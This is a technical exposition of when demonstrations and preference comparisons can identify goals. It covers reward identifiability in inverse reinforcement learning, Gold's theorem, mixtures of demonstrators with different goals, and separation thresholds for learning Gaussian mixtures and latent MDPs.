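Whether demonstrations can identify the individual rewards depends on a graph with one point for each combination of state and action, and an arrow wherever one combination can follow another. If every point is reachable from every other, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant, given enough steps, exactly when the graph is *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

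Suppose a cleaning robot has to change floors at every step, so all its loops have even length. Adding 5 to the reward for every action upstairs and subtracting 5 for every action downstairs doesn't change its behaviour if rewards are not discounted. All paths with the same start and length contain the same number of upstairs actions, so their totals change by the same amount. If the robot can also stay on one floor for a step, some paths contain more upstairs actions than others, and the same change in rewards can affect its behaviour. Kim and colleagues give the practical example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its movements in a maze, and they recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

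With the deadline, demonstrations can reveal the difference between the original reward and one changed by potential shaping, because the potential of the last state doesn't cancel on a path that stops early. If the hall robot had only one move left, it would go to the charger under the original reward (10 against 0) but to the kitchen under the shaped reward (18 against 10).

These positive results assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factors and the weight on entropy, and that the demonstrator behaves exactly as modelled. Kim and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics and a reward that doesn't change over time. For demonstrators who never make mistakes, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh that recovers rewards only up to scale and a constant, even with suitably chosen environments.

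Research on the sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning often estimates the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrator's policy, often called the *feasible set*, rather than a single reward. The estimate is accurate if every reward in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. More demonstrations make the boundaries of the set more precise, but they don't reduce it to one reward.

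### An unknown way of choosing

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that doesn't know how the demonstrator chooses. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, and any reward function fits that policy because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person did.

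Suppose the sorter gives an X to 90% of the animal sentences and a Y to 90% of the others. The sorter could be following the animal rule and erring 10% of the time, or following the opposite rule and erring 90% of the time. Both explanations give every batch of labelled sentences the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1. New environments don't solve the problem, since someone who reliably does the opposite of what they intend may do so there too.

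An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd explanations are almost as simple as the policy:

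- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The person gets a reward for exactly the actions they take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for exactly those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an *anchoring* experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to specify the difference. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and by how much people disagree about what is rational.

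Even if that conjecture were false, a preference for simple explanations would barely distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. Designing a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code would require already knowing that explanation.

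A learner that acts on such a guess can do serious damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which that policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Some algorithms build in such assumptions. Evans and colleagues, for example, specify particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer a person's biases and preferences together. Other researchers start with a near-rational planner and let the data adjust it.

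Another proposal treats apparent mistakes as a good use of limited thinking time, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice and would also require human goals to roughly match evolution's, which they do not. In the thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) expects psychology and machine learning to improve models of human choice but never to make them perfect. Skalse therefore studies how wrong a model can be before it leads to the wrong reward.

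None of these replies contradicts the theorem, because each adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Sometimes the learner needs very little extra information. For example, if it assumes that the sorter is right more often than wrong, it can rule out the opposite of the animal rule.

That assumption helps much less in ruling out a near neighbour. In the lopsided source, where the animal and outdoor rules disagree on 2% of sentences, a sorter could follow the outdoor rule but always take animals to be outdoors and people to be indoors. This sorter would apply the outdoor rule correctly 98% of the time, yet write the same letters as someone who follows the animal rule without error. A smaller bias can hide the intended rule when its neighbour is nearer. General confidence in the sorter's competence is therefore not enough to exclude the outdoor rule, and the learner has to know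 that the sorter doesn't have this particular bias.

### Seeing only what is allowed

Suppose the sorter now hands over only sentences from the X pile, instead of examples of both X and Y. Every sentence that fits the animal rule also fits the broader rule "X if the sentence mentions an animal or an outdoor place". The broader rule would also allow "The judge is in the canyon", but the learner can't conclude anything from that sentence's absence without knowing how the sorter picks the examples. Similarly, recordings of a robot that always goes straight to its charger don't show whether the kitchen is forbidden or just out of the way.

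E. Mark Gold proved the classic result on this problem in 1967, for learning a language from examples of its sentences. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) explains the argument clearly. A language is a set of sentences, like the X pile. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order, with every sentence in the language appearing at least once, and it guesses the language after each sentence it receives. It *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses are correct from some point on, although it need not know when it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, the same learner has to succeed for every language in the class and every order of sentences.

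By Gold's theorem, no learner can do this if the class contains an endless chain of languages, each larger than the one before, and the language that combines them all. The length rules from earlier, here with limits from six words upwards, form such a chain, and the plain animal rule is the language that combines them.

A teacher can make any learner fail by choosing which sentences to show in response to its guesses. The teacher shows animal sentences of at most six words until the learner guesses a limit of six, then includes seven-word sentences until the learner guesses seven, and so on, making sure that every permitted sentence eventually appears. If the learner never guesses the current limit, the teacher never raises it, and the learner never finds the correct rule. If the learner guesses each new limit, the teacher eventually shows animal sentences of every length. The correct rule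 is then the plain animal rule, but the learner never settles on it because it keeps changing its guess.

Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The theorem does not imply that complicated languages are hard to learn. A learner that always guesses the same language learns that language, however complicated it is, and an infinite class of languages is easy to learn if no two share a sentence, since one sentence identifies the language. A better memory or a preference for certain guesses doesn't help, because the theorem covers every possible learner. Removing candidates can help. Without the plain animal rule, a learner could always guess the length of the longest sentence so far and would eventually be right.

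In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Each language in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language in the class contains in full, where "smaller" means a proper subset of the first. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can safely guess that language, because the true one cannot be a smaller one. If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales.

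A single eight-word animal sentence is a tell-tale for the rule with an eight-word limit, because every rule with a lower limit excludes it. The plain animal rule, with no length limit, has no tell-tale, because any finite set of animal sentences also fits the narrower rule whose limit is the length of the longest sentence in the set.

Seeing the Y pile as well would solve this. The learner could guess that there is no limit until it sees an animal sentence with a Y, and from then on guess that the limit is the length of the longest animal sentence it has seen with an X. For every rule in the set, this guess is eventually correct. Gold's theorem also applies only to naming the language, and producing more correct sentences can be easier.

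Knowing how the sorter picks the examples can also help, because the absence of a sentence then becomes evidence. Suppose the learner knows that the sentences are random draws from the X pile. If subjects and places are independent with even odds, then under the broader rule a third of the pile would be sentences about people outdoors. Ten draws would include none of them only 1.7% of the time. In the lopsided source, these sentences would make up just one in 51 of the pile, and it would take 152 draws to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

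## Can goals be recovered when the demonstrators want different things?

The learner can recover the goals if the demonstrations are grouped by person and each person gives enough of them. With one letter from each sorter, the divided office (70% animal rule, 30% outdoor rule) looks the same as a careless office, where everyone follows the animal rule but errs 30% of the time. If each sorter labels two sentences like "The duck is in the museum", every sorter in the divided office writes the same letter twice, while 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of those in the careless office write two different letters.

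When the two rules disagree on a sentence, each sorter has some probability *q* of writing the letter that the animal rule requires. This probability is 1 for a sorter who reliably follows the animal rule and 0 for one who reliably follows the outdoor rule. Sorters with the same *q* belong to the same component, and the learner has to find the values of *q* and the share of sorters with each value.

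### One demonstration per person

A mixture is identifiable if no other mixture under consideration gives the observed data the same distribution. Mixtures that differ only in the order of their components count as the same mixture.

If each sorter labels one sentence, the learner sees only how often the letter matches the animal rule, which is the average of *q*. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of two populations that this average can't distinguish. In one, half the sorters have *q* = 3/4 and the other half have *q* = 1/4. In the other, half have *q* = 1 and half have *q* = 0. The average is 1/2 in both, so even with one answer from each of a million sorters, the learner can't tell whether they are unreliable or firmly divided.

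The average is more useful to a learner that already knows the components. If every sorter reliably follows one of the two rules, 70% X's on ducks in museums means 70% of the sorters follow the animal rule. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) studies similar problems in economics, where the analyst has a list of possible chooser types. In some of its examples, people's choices identify the share of each type, and data from several choice occasions also identify how each type randomises.

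The same problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which people pick the better of two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split can come from noise, from lasting disagreement or from people who have no preference but must pick something. These causes call for different responses, such as averaging out the noise, personalising the answers or asking more questions, but anonymous choices can't show which response is right.

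Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. In the notation used here, the gap between these rates is twice the variance of *q*. It is 42 percentage points in the divided office, where sorters never contradict themselves, and zero in the careless one. The comparison assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so someone who repeats a remembered answer will look more decided than they are. To learn how many people have no preference, the learner also has to let them abstain.

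Anonymous comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short summaries, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win just over half of their comparisons with either alternative, so direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, favours them.

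Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons can identify the ranking by average reward. If two comparisons are known to come from the same person, one can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO. A consistent method exists when every type of annotator provides labels. In a test with simulated preferences about length, a reward model trained on labels that all three types agreed on matched the true average ranking in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels.

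### Two populations that pairs cannot separate

Two demonstrations per person reveal how much people vary, but this may not be enough to recover their goals. Consider two populations of sorters:

- In population A, half the people follow the animal rule 20% of the time and half follow it 80% of the time.
- In population B, 64% of people follow it 27.5% of the time and 36% follow it 90% of the time.

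The average of *q* is 0.5 in both. The chance that a random person follows the rule twice is the average of *q*², which is also the same:

$$0.5(0.2^2)+0.5(0.8^2)=0.64(0.275^2)+0.36(0.9^2)=0.34.$$

The populations differ only when people give a third demonstration.

| Times a person follows the animal rule | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 out of 2 | 32.0% | 32.0% |
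| 0 out of 2 | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 3 out of 3 | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| 2 out of 3 | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| 1 out of 3 | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 0 out of 3 | 26.0% | 24.4% |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to do what most people want. Population A is evenly split, while nearly two thirds of population B lean towards the outdoor rule. Even with unlimited pairs, a learner couldn't tell whether there was a majority.

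With triples, a normal approximation gives the number of people needed. Score each person by the difference between the two populations' probabilities for that person's result (B minus A), divided by A's probability. The average score is 0 in A and about 0.0205 in B, with a standard deviation of about 0.143 in both. For a 5% chance of error either way, the expected totals for *N* people must be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart:

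$$\frac{0.0205\,N}{0.143\sqrt N}=3.29,$$

so *N* is about 530. All four results are needed to do this well. A learner that only counted how many people followed the rule all three times would need about 8,550 people, because that share differs by only 1.6 percentage points.

These figures assume that every sentence separates the two rules. In the lopsided source, only 2% do, so three random sentences all separate the rules once in 125,000 times. If the populations behave identically on the other sentences, only these triples help tell A from B, and the number of people needed rises to about 66 million. Collecting about 150 sentences from each person would be much better, because they would include three separating ones on average.

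### Why 2*m* − 1 demonstrations are enough

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, study data that come in groups, such as several demonstrations from each person. They prove that 2*m* − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of *m* different distributions. For every *m* of at least 2, some mixtures can't be identified from 2*m* − 2 observations per group. Two goals can therefore require three demonstrations per person, and ten goals can require 19.

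According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022), Teicher had already shown in 1963 that 2*m* − 1 is enough for a simpler kind of data, repeated yes-or-no trials. That case also contains the main idea of the proof.

The averages of *q*, *q*², *q*³ and so on are the *moments* of the population. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) point out in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that *n* yes-or-no observations per person give the first *n* moments and no other information about the population. A mixture with *m* components has 2*m* − 1 unknowns: *m* values of *q* and *m* − 1 weights, since the last weight is whatever remains. This count suggests, but doesn't prove, that 2*m* − 1 moments might be enough.

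To prove it, suppose that two mixtures with at most *m* components each have the same first 2*m* − 1 moments. List every value of *q* that appears in either mixture, at most 2*m* in all, and let *c*ᵢ be the weight of the value *q*ᵢ in one mixture minus its weight in the other. Since the moments match and the weights in each mixture add up to 1,

$$\sum_i c_i\,q_i^{\,j}=0\qquad\text{for } j=0,1,\dots,2m-1.$$

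Adding multiples of these equations shows that Σ*c*ᵢ*f*(*q*ᵢ) = 0 for any polynomial *f* of degree 2*m* − 1 or less. We can choose such an *f* to be zero at every value on the list except one, because this requires at most 2*m* − 1 zeros. Only one term of the sum is then left, so its *c*ᵢ must be zero. Repeating this for each value shows that the two mixtures give every value the same weight, so the mixtures are the same.

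With one moment fewer, the argument fails because, for any 2*m* different values of *q*, some nonzero weight differences satisfy all the equations. Their signs alternate from the lowest value of *q* to the highest. The positive differences make up one mixture and the negative ones make up another. The values 0.2, 0.275, 0.8 and 0.9 give populations A and B.

For demonstrations with more than two possible outcomes, Vandermeulen and Scott replace the numbers *q*ᵢ with whole distributions, and powers of *q* with the joint distribution of several independent observations from the same component. They show that for any 2*m* different distributions, the joint distributions of 2*m* − 1 observations are *linearly independent*, so none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. The difference between the two mixtures must therefore be zero again.

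The theorem requires each person to keep the same goal and error rate throughout, and the demonstrations to be independent. Whether the learner keeps each person's demonstrations together also matters. Vandermeulen and Scott note that some methods break larger groups into pairs or triples, and suggest that this may greatly limit what those methods can learn.

### When the number of goals is unknown

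So far the learner has assumed that there are at most *m* goals. Without that limit, a mixture of more goals may fit the demonstrations equally well. Suppose that in population C, 18% of people always follow the animal rule, 18% never do, and 64% follow it half the time. Its first three moments are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, the same as for population A. Three demonstrations per person therefore identify A among mixtures of two goals but can't rule out a third group.

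A fourth demonstration from each person can distinguish populations A and C, because a random person follows the rule all four times with probability 0.206 in A and 0.220 in C. In *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2016), Vandermeulen and Scott call a mixture *determined* if no other mixture, with any number of components, gives the same data. They prove that 2*m* observations per group are always enough to make a mixture of *m* components determined, and that 2*m* − 1 sometimes aren't.

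If everyone might have a different *q*, no fixed number of demonstrations per person is enough to recover every population exactly, but the learner can still estimate how *q* is distributed. Tian and colleagues measure the error as the average distance that people's estimated values of *q* would have to move to match the true distribution. With *t* observations per person and enough people, this error is at most of order 1/*t*, compared with 1/√*t* for a learner that uses each person's observed frequency. No method can improve on the 1/*t* rate for every population, because for some populations the expected error is above 1/(4*t*) however many people there are, or about 0.083 with three demonstrations each. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood also achieves the best rate when the number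 of people is very large compared with *t*.

### More informative demonstrations

A yes-or-no answer gives very little information about a person's goal. Each person may need to give fewer demonstrations if each one has more possible outcomes, such as the route a robot takes instead of whether it reached the charger.

If the components are linearly independent, three demonstrations per person identify the mixture and four determine it, however many goals there are. Adding a sorter who tosses a coin to choose between two existing rules breaks this condition, because that sorter's behaviour is the average of the behaviour under those rules. For example, if the animal rule's followers have *q* = 0.9, the outdoor rule's followers have *q* = 0.1 and the coin-tossers have *q* = 0.5, the three components require the full 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 demonstrations per person, although only two rules are involved.

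Pairs are enough under a stronger condition called *joint irreducibility*. It means that a weighted sum of the components can be a probability distribution only if none of the weights is negative. This holds, for example, if each component sometimes produces an outcome that the others never produce. Reliable followers of the two rules meet this condition, since only those following the animal rule put an X on a duck in a museum and only those following the outdoor rule put a Y on it. Once the learner sees that nobody contradicts themselves, it knows every *q* is 0 or 1, so the average gives the shares.

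The groups in population A don't meet the condition. Taking 1.25 times the 80% group's behaviour and subtracting 0.25 times the 20% group's behaviour gives a sorter who follows the animal rule 95% of the time. Such a sorter is possible, even though one weight is negative.

Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher cover the cases between no assumptions and full linear independence. If any *k* of the *m* components are linearly independent, *n* demonstrations per person identify the mixture whenever

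$$2m-1\le(k-1)\,n,$$

and this condition can't be weakened. Any two different distributions are linearly independent, so *k* is at least 2, which gives the original theorem.

| Assumption about ten different goals | Demonstrations per person to identify the mixture | To determine it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 |
| Any seven components are linearly independent | 4 | 4 |
| All components are linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
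| The components are jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also show that *d* randomly chosen distributions over *d* possible outcomes are linearly independent with probability 1. Real goals aren't random, though, and near neighbours can be linearly independent but so similar that telling them apart takes an enormous number of people.

People may also answer several different questions instead of repeating one. A sorter might be more reliable about ducks than about whales, so *q* can vary with the sentence as well as the person. If a person's answers are independent once the learner knows their component, the data come from a *mixture of product distributions*. According to *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2021), 2*m* − 1 yes-or-no questions are again enough, provided that no two components have the same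 *q* on any of those questions. The algorithm combines answers to different questions to infer what repeated answers to a single question would have shown.

Some mixtures can be identified with fewer questions. A result can be useful even if it has rare exceptions. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability from *generic* identifiability, which allows a set of exceptions with zero volume among the possible mixtures. A mixture in which one goal is exactly the average of two others could be an exception.

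### Knowing the population but not the person

Even if the learner knows the population exactly, it may not know what a particular person wants. In population A, the best guess after three demonstrations is whichever rule the person followed more often. This guess is wrong for 10.4% of people, and studying more people doesn't help. To get the error rate below 1%, the learner needs 13 demonstrations from the same person.

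The reverse can also happen. Tian and colleagues imagine records of whether each of a million people had the flu in each of the past five years. Five years are too few to estimate one person's risk accurately, but the records together can show whether most people have similar risks or some are much more prone to flu than others.

The population also affects what a learner can infer from one person's demonstrations. If someone follows the animal rule in two out of three demonstrations, the probability that they belong to the group that usually follows it is 80% in population A but only 45% in population B. A learner with only pairs from everyone else couldn't tell which probability applies.

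A person's component still describes only their behaviour. Goals that always produce the same behaviour share a component, and someone with a *q* of 0.2 could want the animal rule but usually get it wrong.

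## How far apart must mixed goals be for a feasible number of demonstrations?

Even when a mixture of goals is identifiable, learning it can require demonstrations from more people than anyone could recruit. The number needed depends mainly on how far apart the goals are relative to the noise in each person's behaviour. For one standard model, researchers know fairly precisely how far apart the goals must be.

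The model uses measurements instead of letters. Suppose each sorter rates how well each of 50 sentences fits their rule, aiming for 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't, but makes random errors. One demonstration is now a set of 50 ratings, or a point in 50-dimensional space. Each goal has a *centre*, the ratings that someone with that goal would give without errors. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, each component is a *spherical Gaussian*, a round cloud of points around its centre.

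If the animal rule and the outdoor rule disagree on one sentence in 50, as in the lopsided source, their centres are 1 apart. With σ = 2, their separation is 0.5.

The learner sees one point from each person and must find the *k* centres without knowing who has which of the *k* equally common goals. Because it knows the shape of the cloud of points around each centre, one demonstration each from an unlimited number of people would be enough. With yes-or-no answers, 2*m* − 1 might be needed from each person.

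### The square root of log *k*

Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) proved in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that the number of points a learner needs changes sharply at a separation of about √(log *k*). If all the centres are at least a certain constant times √(log *k*) apart, the number grows only *polynomially*, meaning no faster than a fixed power of *k*, of the number of ratings *d* and of the precision required. If the separation is of a smaller order, some mixtures require more points than any fixed power of *k*.

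A rough calculation shows where the square root of a logarithm comes from. At separation *s*, the noise moves a point more than halfway towards a given other centre with probability at most e^(−*s*²/8). With *k* − 1 other centres at that distance, the chance that the point lands closer to any of them than to its own is less than *k*e^(−*s*²/8). This bound falls below 1 once *s* is greater than √(8 ln *k*), which grows slowly with the number of goals, from 4.9 for 20 goals to 7.4 for a thousand and 10.5 for a million.

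### Why closer mixtures look alike

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. There are far more mixtures than ways for their data to differ noticeably, so two confusable mixtures must exist, but the argument doesn't construct them.

Regev and Vijayaraghavan scatter *k*² points at random in a ball whose dimension is proportional to log *k*. With high probability, the points are all reasonably far apart. Any *k* of them could be the centres of a mixture, so there are at least *k*^*k* possible mixtures.

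The next step is to describe each mixture by the low moments of its centres, which include averages of products when each person gives several ratings. The proof needs only about log *k* orders of moments. If mixtures whose moments nearly agree are given the same description, there are fewer than e^*k* descriptions. Since *k*^*k* is much larger than e^*k* when *k* is large, nearly every mixture shares its description with another.

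Finally, mixtures with nearly equal low moments produce data with nearly the same distribution. The proof treats each arrangement of centres as a sum of waves. Gaussian noise almost completely removes the high-frequency waves, and the low moments almost completely determine the low-frequency ones. So the total variation distance between the two mixtures is at most about *k*^(−*C*) per point, and by the two-point method a learner needs at least about *k*^*C* points to tell them apart. The exponent *C* can be arbitrarily large if the separation is a small enough multiple of √(log *k*).

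Almost every random arrangement of centres in so few dimensions has such a double, so the difficulty isn't limited to contrived cases. But the theorem is about growth rates and doesn't apply to a mixture of 20 goals. The proof as written takes *C* to be at least 68 and *k* to be at least *C*⁸, which is over 400 trillion. Doubling *C* also shrinks the separation the theorem covers by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

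The same effect appears in small mixtures. Suppose each person gives one rating on a wider scale, and there are three equally common goals. In one population the centres are 0, 4 and 5, and in the other they are 1, 2 and 6. Each set sums to 9 and its squares sum to 41, so the populations have the same mean and variance. They first differ in the third moment, which depends on whether the isolated group gives low or high ratings. If σ is 5, a learner needs about 12,000 people to tell the populations apart with a 5% chance of error. If σ is 10, it needs about 520,000.

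A learner that only had to match the overall distribution wouldn't need to tell such mixtures apart. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) shows that about *kd*²/ε² points are enough to match it, whatever the separation.

### What happens as two goals merge

When the noise is large compared with the gaps, the number of people needed to distinguish two candidate explanations grows as the 2*r*th power of the ratio of noise to gap, where *r* is the order of the first moment in which they differ.

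When two equally common goals have centres a distance Δ apart and each person gives one rating, the learner has to test whether there are two groups. If σ is known, it can look for extra variance, which is the second moment. If σ is unknown, a single noisier group would have the same variance, so the learner has to check whether the distribution of ratings is flatter than a bell curve, which depends on the fourth moment.

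This test needs about 37,000 people for a 5% chance of error either way when the gap equals the noise. It needs 5.4 million when the gap is half the noise, and 1.2 billion when it is a quarter. If the noise level is known, the variance test needs only about 5,900 people at a gap of half the noise.

Telling two groups apart takes even more demonstrations if they may differ in size and noise. There are then five unknowns: two centres, two noise levels and one share. Two different mixtures can agree on their first five moments and first differ in the sixth, so the number of demonstrations needed grows as a twelfth power. Hardt and Price proved in *Tight bounds for learning a mixture of two gaussians* (2015) that this power is necessary and sufficient in the worst case.

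| What the learner knows about the two groups | First moment that settles the question | Effect of halving a small gap on the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes and a known noise level | Second | 16 times as many |
| Equal sizes and the same unknown noise level | Fourth | 256 times as many |
| Neither the sizes nor the two noise levels | Sixth | 4,096 times as many |

As the number of goals grows, two different mixtures can agree on more of their moments. Regev and Vijayaraghavan cite a result by Moitra and Valiant that learning a mixture of *k* components can take a number of points exponential in *k*. This can happen even with one measurement per person, when the centres are about 1/√*k* apart in units of the noise.

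### Fewer measurements per person

With few measurements, goals can be closer together than √(log *k*) and still be learnable. On a line, each centre has at most two immediate neighbours, however many goals there are. In a space with many dimensions, a centre can have many neighbours at the same distance, and noise can make a demonstration of its goal look like it came from any of them.

*A Fourier Approach to Mixture Learning* (Qiao, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2022) puts the separation threshold at about *d*/√(log *k*), apart from a very slowly growing factor, when the dimension *d* is somewhat smaller than log *k*. With one measurement, a separation of roughly 1/√(log *k*) is therefore enough, and the required separation shrinks as the number of goals *k* grows.

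Their method averages the wave e^(iξ*X*) over the data, where *X* is a measurement and ξ is a frequency. The result is a sum of waves, one per centre, multiplied by e^(−ξ²/2) because of the noise. High frequencies reveal small gaps, but their signal is so faint that estimating it takes about *k*²e^(O(ξ²)) points. The simplest version for one measurement needs *k*^(O(1/Δ²)) points in total, with Δ in units of the noise. If the unspecified constant were 1, twenty goals would require 20 points at a gap of 1, 160,000 at a gap of a half and more than 10²⁰ at a gap of a quarter. A refined version gives extra weight to points near where the learner is looking for a centre, which brings the method close to the threshold.

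### Above the threshold

Once the goals are far enough apart, estimating them without knowing who has which goal takes almost no more data than estimating them with that knowledge. With each person's goal labelled, estimating all *k* centres to within εσ takes about *kd*/ε² people, or *d*/ε² per group. *The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2020) shows that the same number is enough without labels, up to logarithmic factors, for any ε up to about 1/*k*. For *k* = 20 goals, *d* = 50 ratings and ε = 0.05, *kd*/ε² is 400,000.

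The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses its current estimates to calculate how likely each person is to have each goal. Then it recalculates each centre as an average of everyone's ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Above the threshold, the algorithm puts nearly all of the weight for most people on the right goal, and the errors shrink by a constant factor each round.

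However, EM needs good starting estimates, because with more than two components it can converge to a wrong answer. The proof therefore starts from rough centres found by another method, which may take too long to run in practice.

### From separation to demonstrations per person

The centres are usually beyond the learner's control, but it can reduce the noise by asking each person for more demonstrations. The average of *n* independent demonstrations has a standard deviation of σ/√*n* in each rating, which multiplies the separation by √*n*. If the theorem requires a separation of *c*√(ln *k*), the learner needs

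$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}\ge c\sqrt{\ln k},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge c^2\ln k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For 20 goals, this is about 12*c*² demonstrations per person when the smallest gap is half the noise, and 300*c*² when it is a tenth of the noise. Increasing the number of goals from 20 to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by only 2.3, while halving the gap multiplies it by four. In the ratings example, Δ² is the number of sentences on which two rules disagree, so the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/*p*, as it was for a single sorter.

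Kwon and Caramanis's theorem requires the constant *c* to be more than 128, which would mean over 196,000 demonstrations from each person at a gap of half the noise and 4.9 million at a tenth. These figures are a poor basis for planning a study, because they reflect what the proof can handle rather than what learning needs. Kwon and Caramanis conjecture that EM, given a good start, works at smaller separations. Regev and Vijayaraghavan also mention experiments by Srebro and colleagues in which such iterative methods succeeded at much smaller separations than the theory of the time required. The formula is a more reliable guide to how the required number of demonstrations scales.

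Even well below the threshold, extra demonstrations from the same people are worth far more than extra people. Take the two equally common goals from before, with a gap of half the noise and an unknown noise level:

| Demonstrations per person | Gap after averaging, in units of the noise | People needed | Total demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.4 million | 5.4 million |
| 4 | 1 | 37,000 | 148,000 |
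| 16 | 2 | 675 | 10,800 |

The learner could manage with even fewer people, since repeated demonstrations also reveal the noise level. But averaging removes only errors that vary independently from one demonstration to the next. If someone always overrates sentences about ducks, collecting more of their ratings won't remove that error.

### How long must a trajectory be?

A sequence of actions contains many small pieces of evidence about the same person, so its length plays the same role as *n*. The closest theory concerns *latent Markov decision processes*, in which one of several environments is drawn at random at the start of each episode. The learner acts in it for a fixed number of steps without being told which one it is. For example, the environment could be a website user whose responses depend on what they want.

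Without separation, the number of episodes needed again grows exponentially with the number of environments. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues prove in *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) that with *S* states, *A* actions and *M* environments, learning to act well can take on the order of (*SA*)^*M* episodes. With ten states and four actions, that is about 100 million episodes for five environments and 10 quadrillion for ten.

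Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, find the episode length at which learning becomes affordable. They assume that for every state and action, any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation distance over what happens next. For *k* environments and a permitted loss of reward ε, a learner that uses polynomially many episodes needs each episode to last at least about

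$$\frac{\log(k/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

steps, and slightly more than this is enough. The formula has the same form as the one for averaged ratings, with the logarithm of the number of possibilities on top and the square of the difference underneath. For 20 environments, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it gives about 600 steps before constants.

Their proof also shows that the threshold applies to distributions other than bell curves. For episodes shorter than a small constant times (log *k*)/δ², they construct up to *k* distributions over a short list of outcomes, with every pair at least δ apart. These distributions split into two groups whose mixtures look almost identical, even when each episode contains a series of observations.

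Work on *multiple-intent* inverse reinforcement learning, which infers several reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations, has weaker guarantees. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) considers demonstrators with different goals, such as taxi drivers who want to save time and others who want to save money. It clusters their trajectories by features and uses the clusters as a starting point for expectation-maximisation (EM). If typical trajectories for different goals are separated by a margin, the error of this starting point falls exponentially as the margin grows, down to a floor set by clustering mistakes.

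The theorem sets no explicit condition on trajectory length. Longer trajectories could widen the margin, but the features are discounted sums, so later steps add less and less. The theorem also assumes that the clustering is mostly right and that the number of goals is known. Its measure of error is how much the next round of EM would change the assignment of trajectories to goals, so EM may not have found the drivers' real goals even when the error is small and the assignments have nearly settled.

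### Enough data but not enough time

A learner can have enough data to determine the centres and still have no practical way to compute them. Regev and Vijayaraghavan's general method needs few points but takes time exponential in *k*. Later methods are faster but need more data, and results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that any fast method will need some of this extra data.

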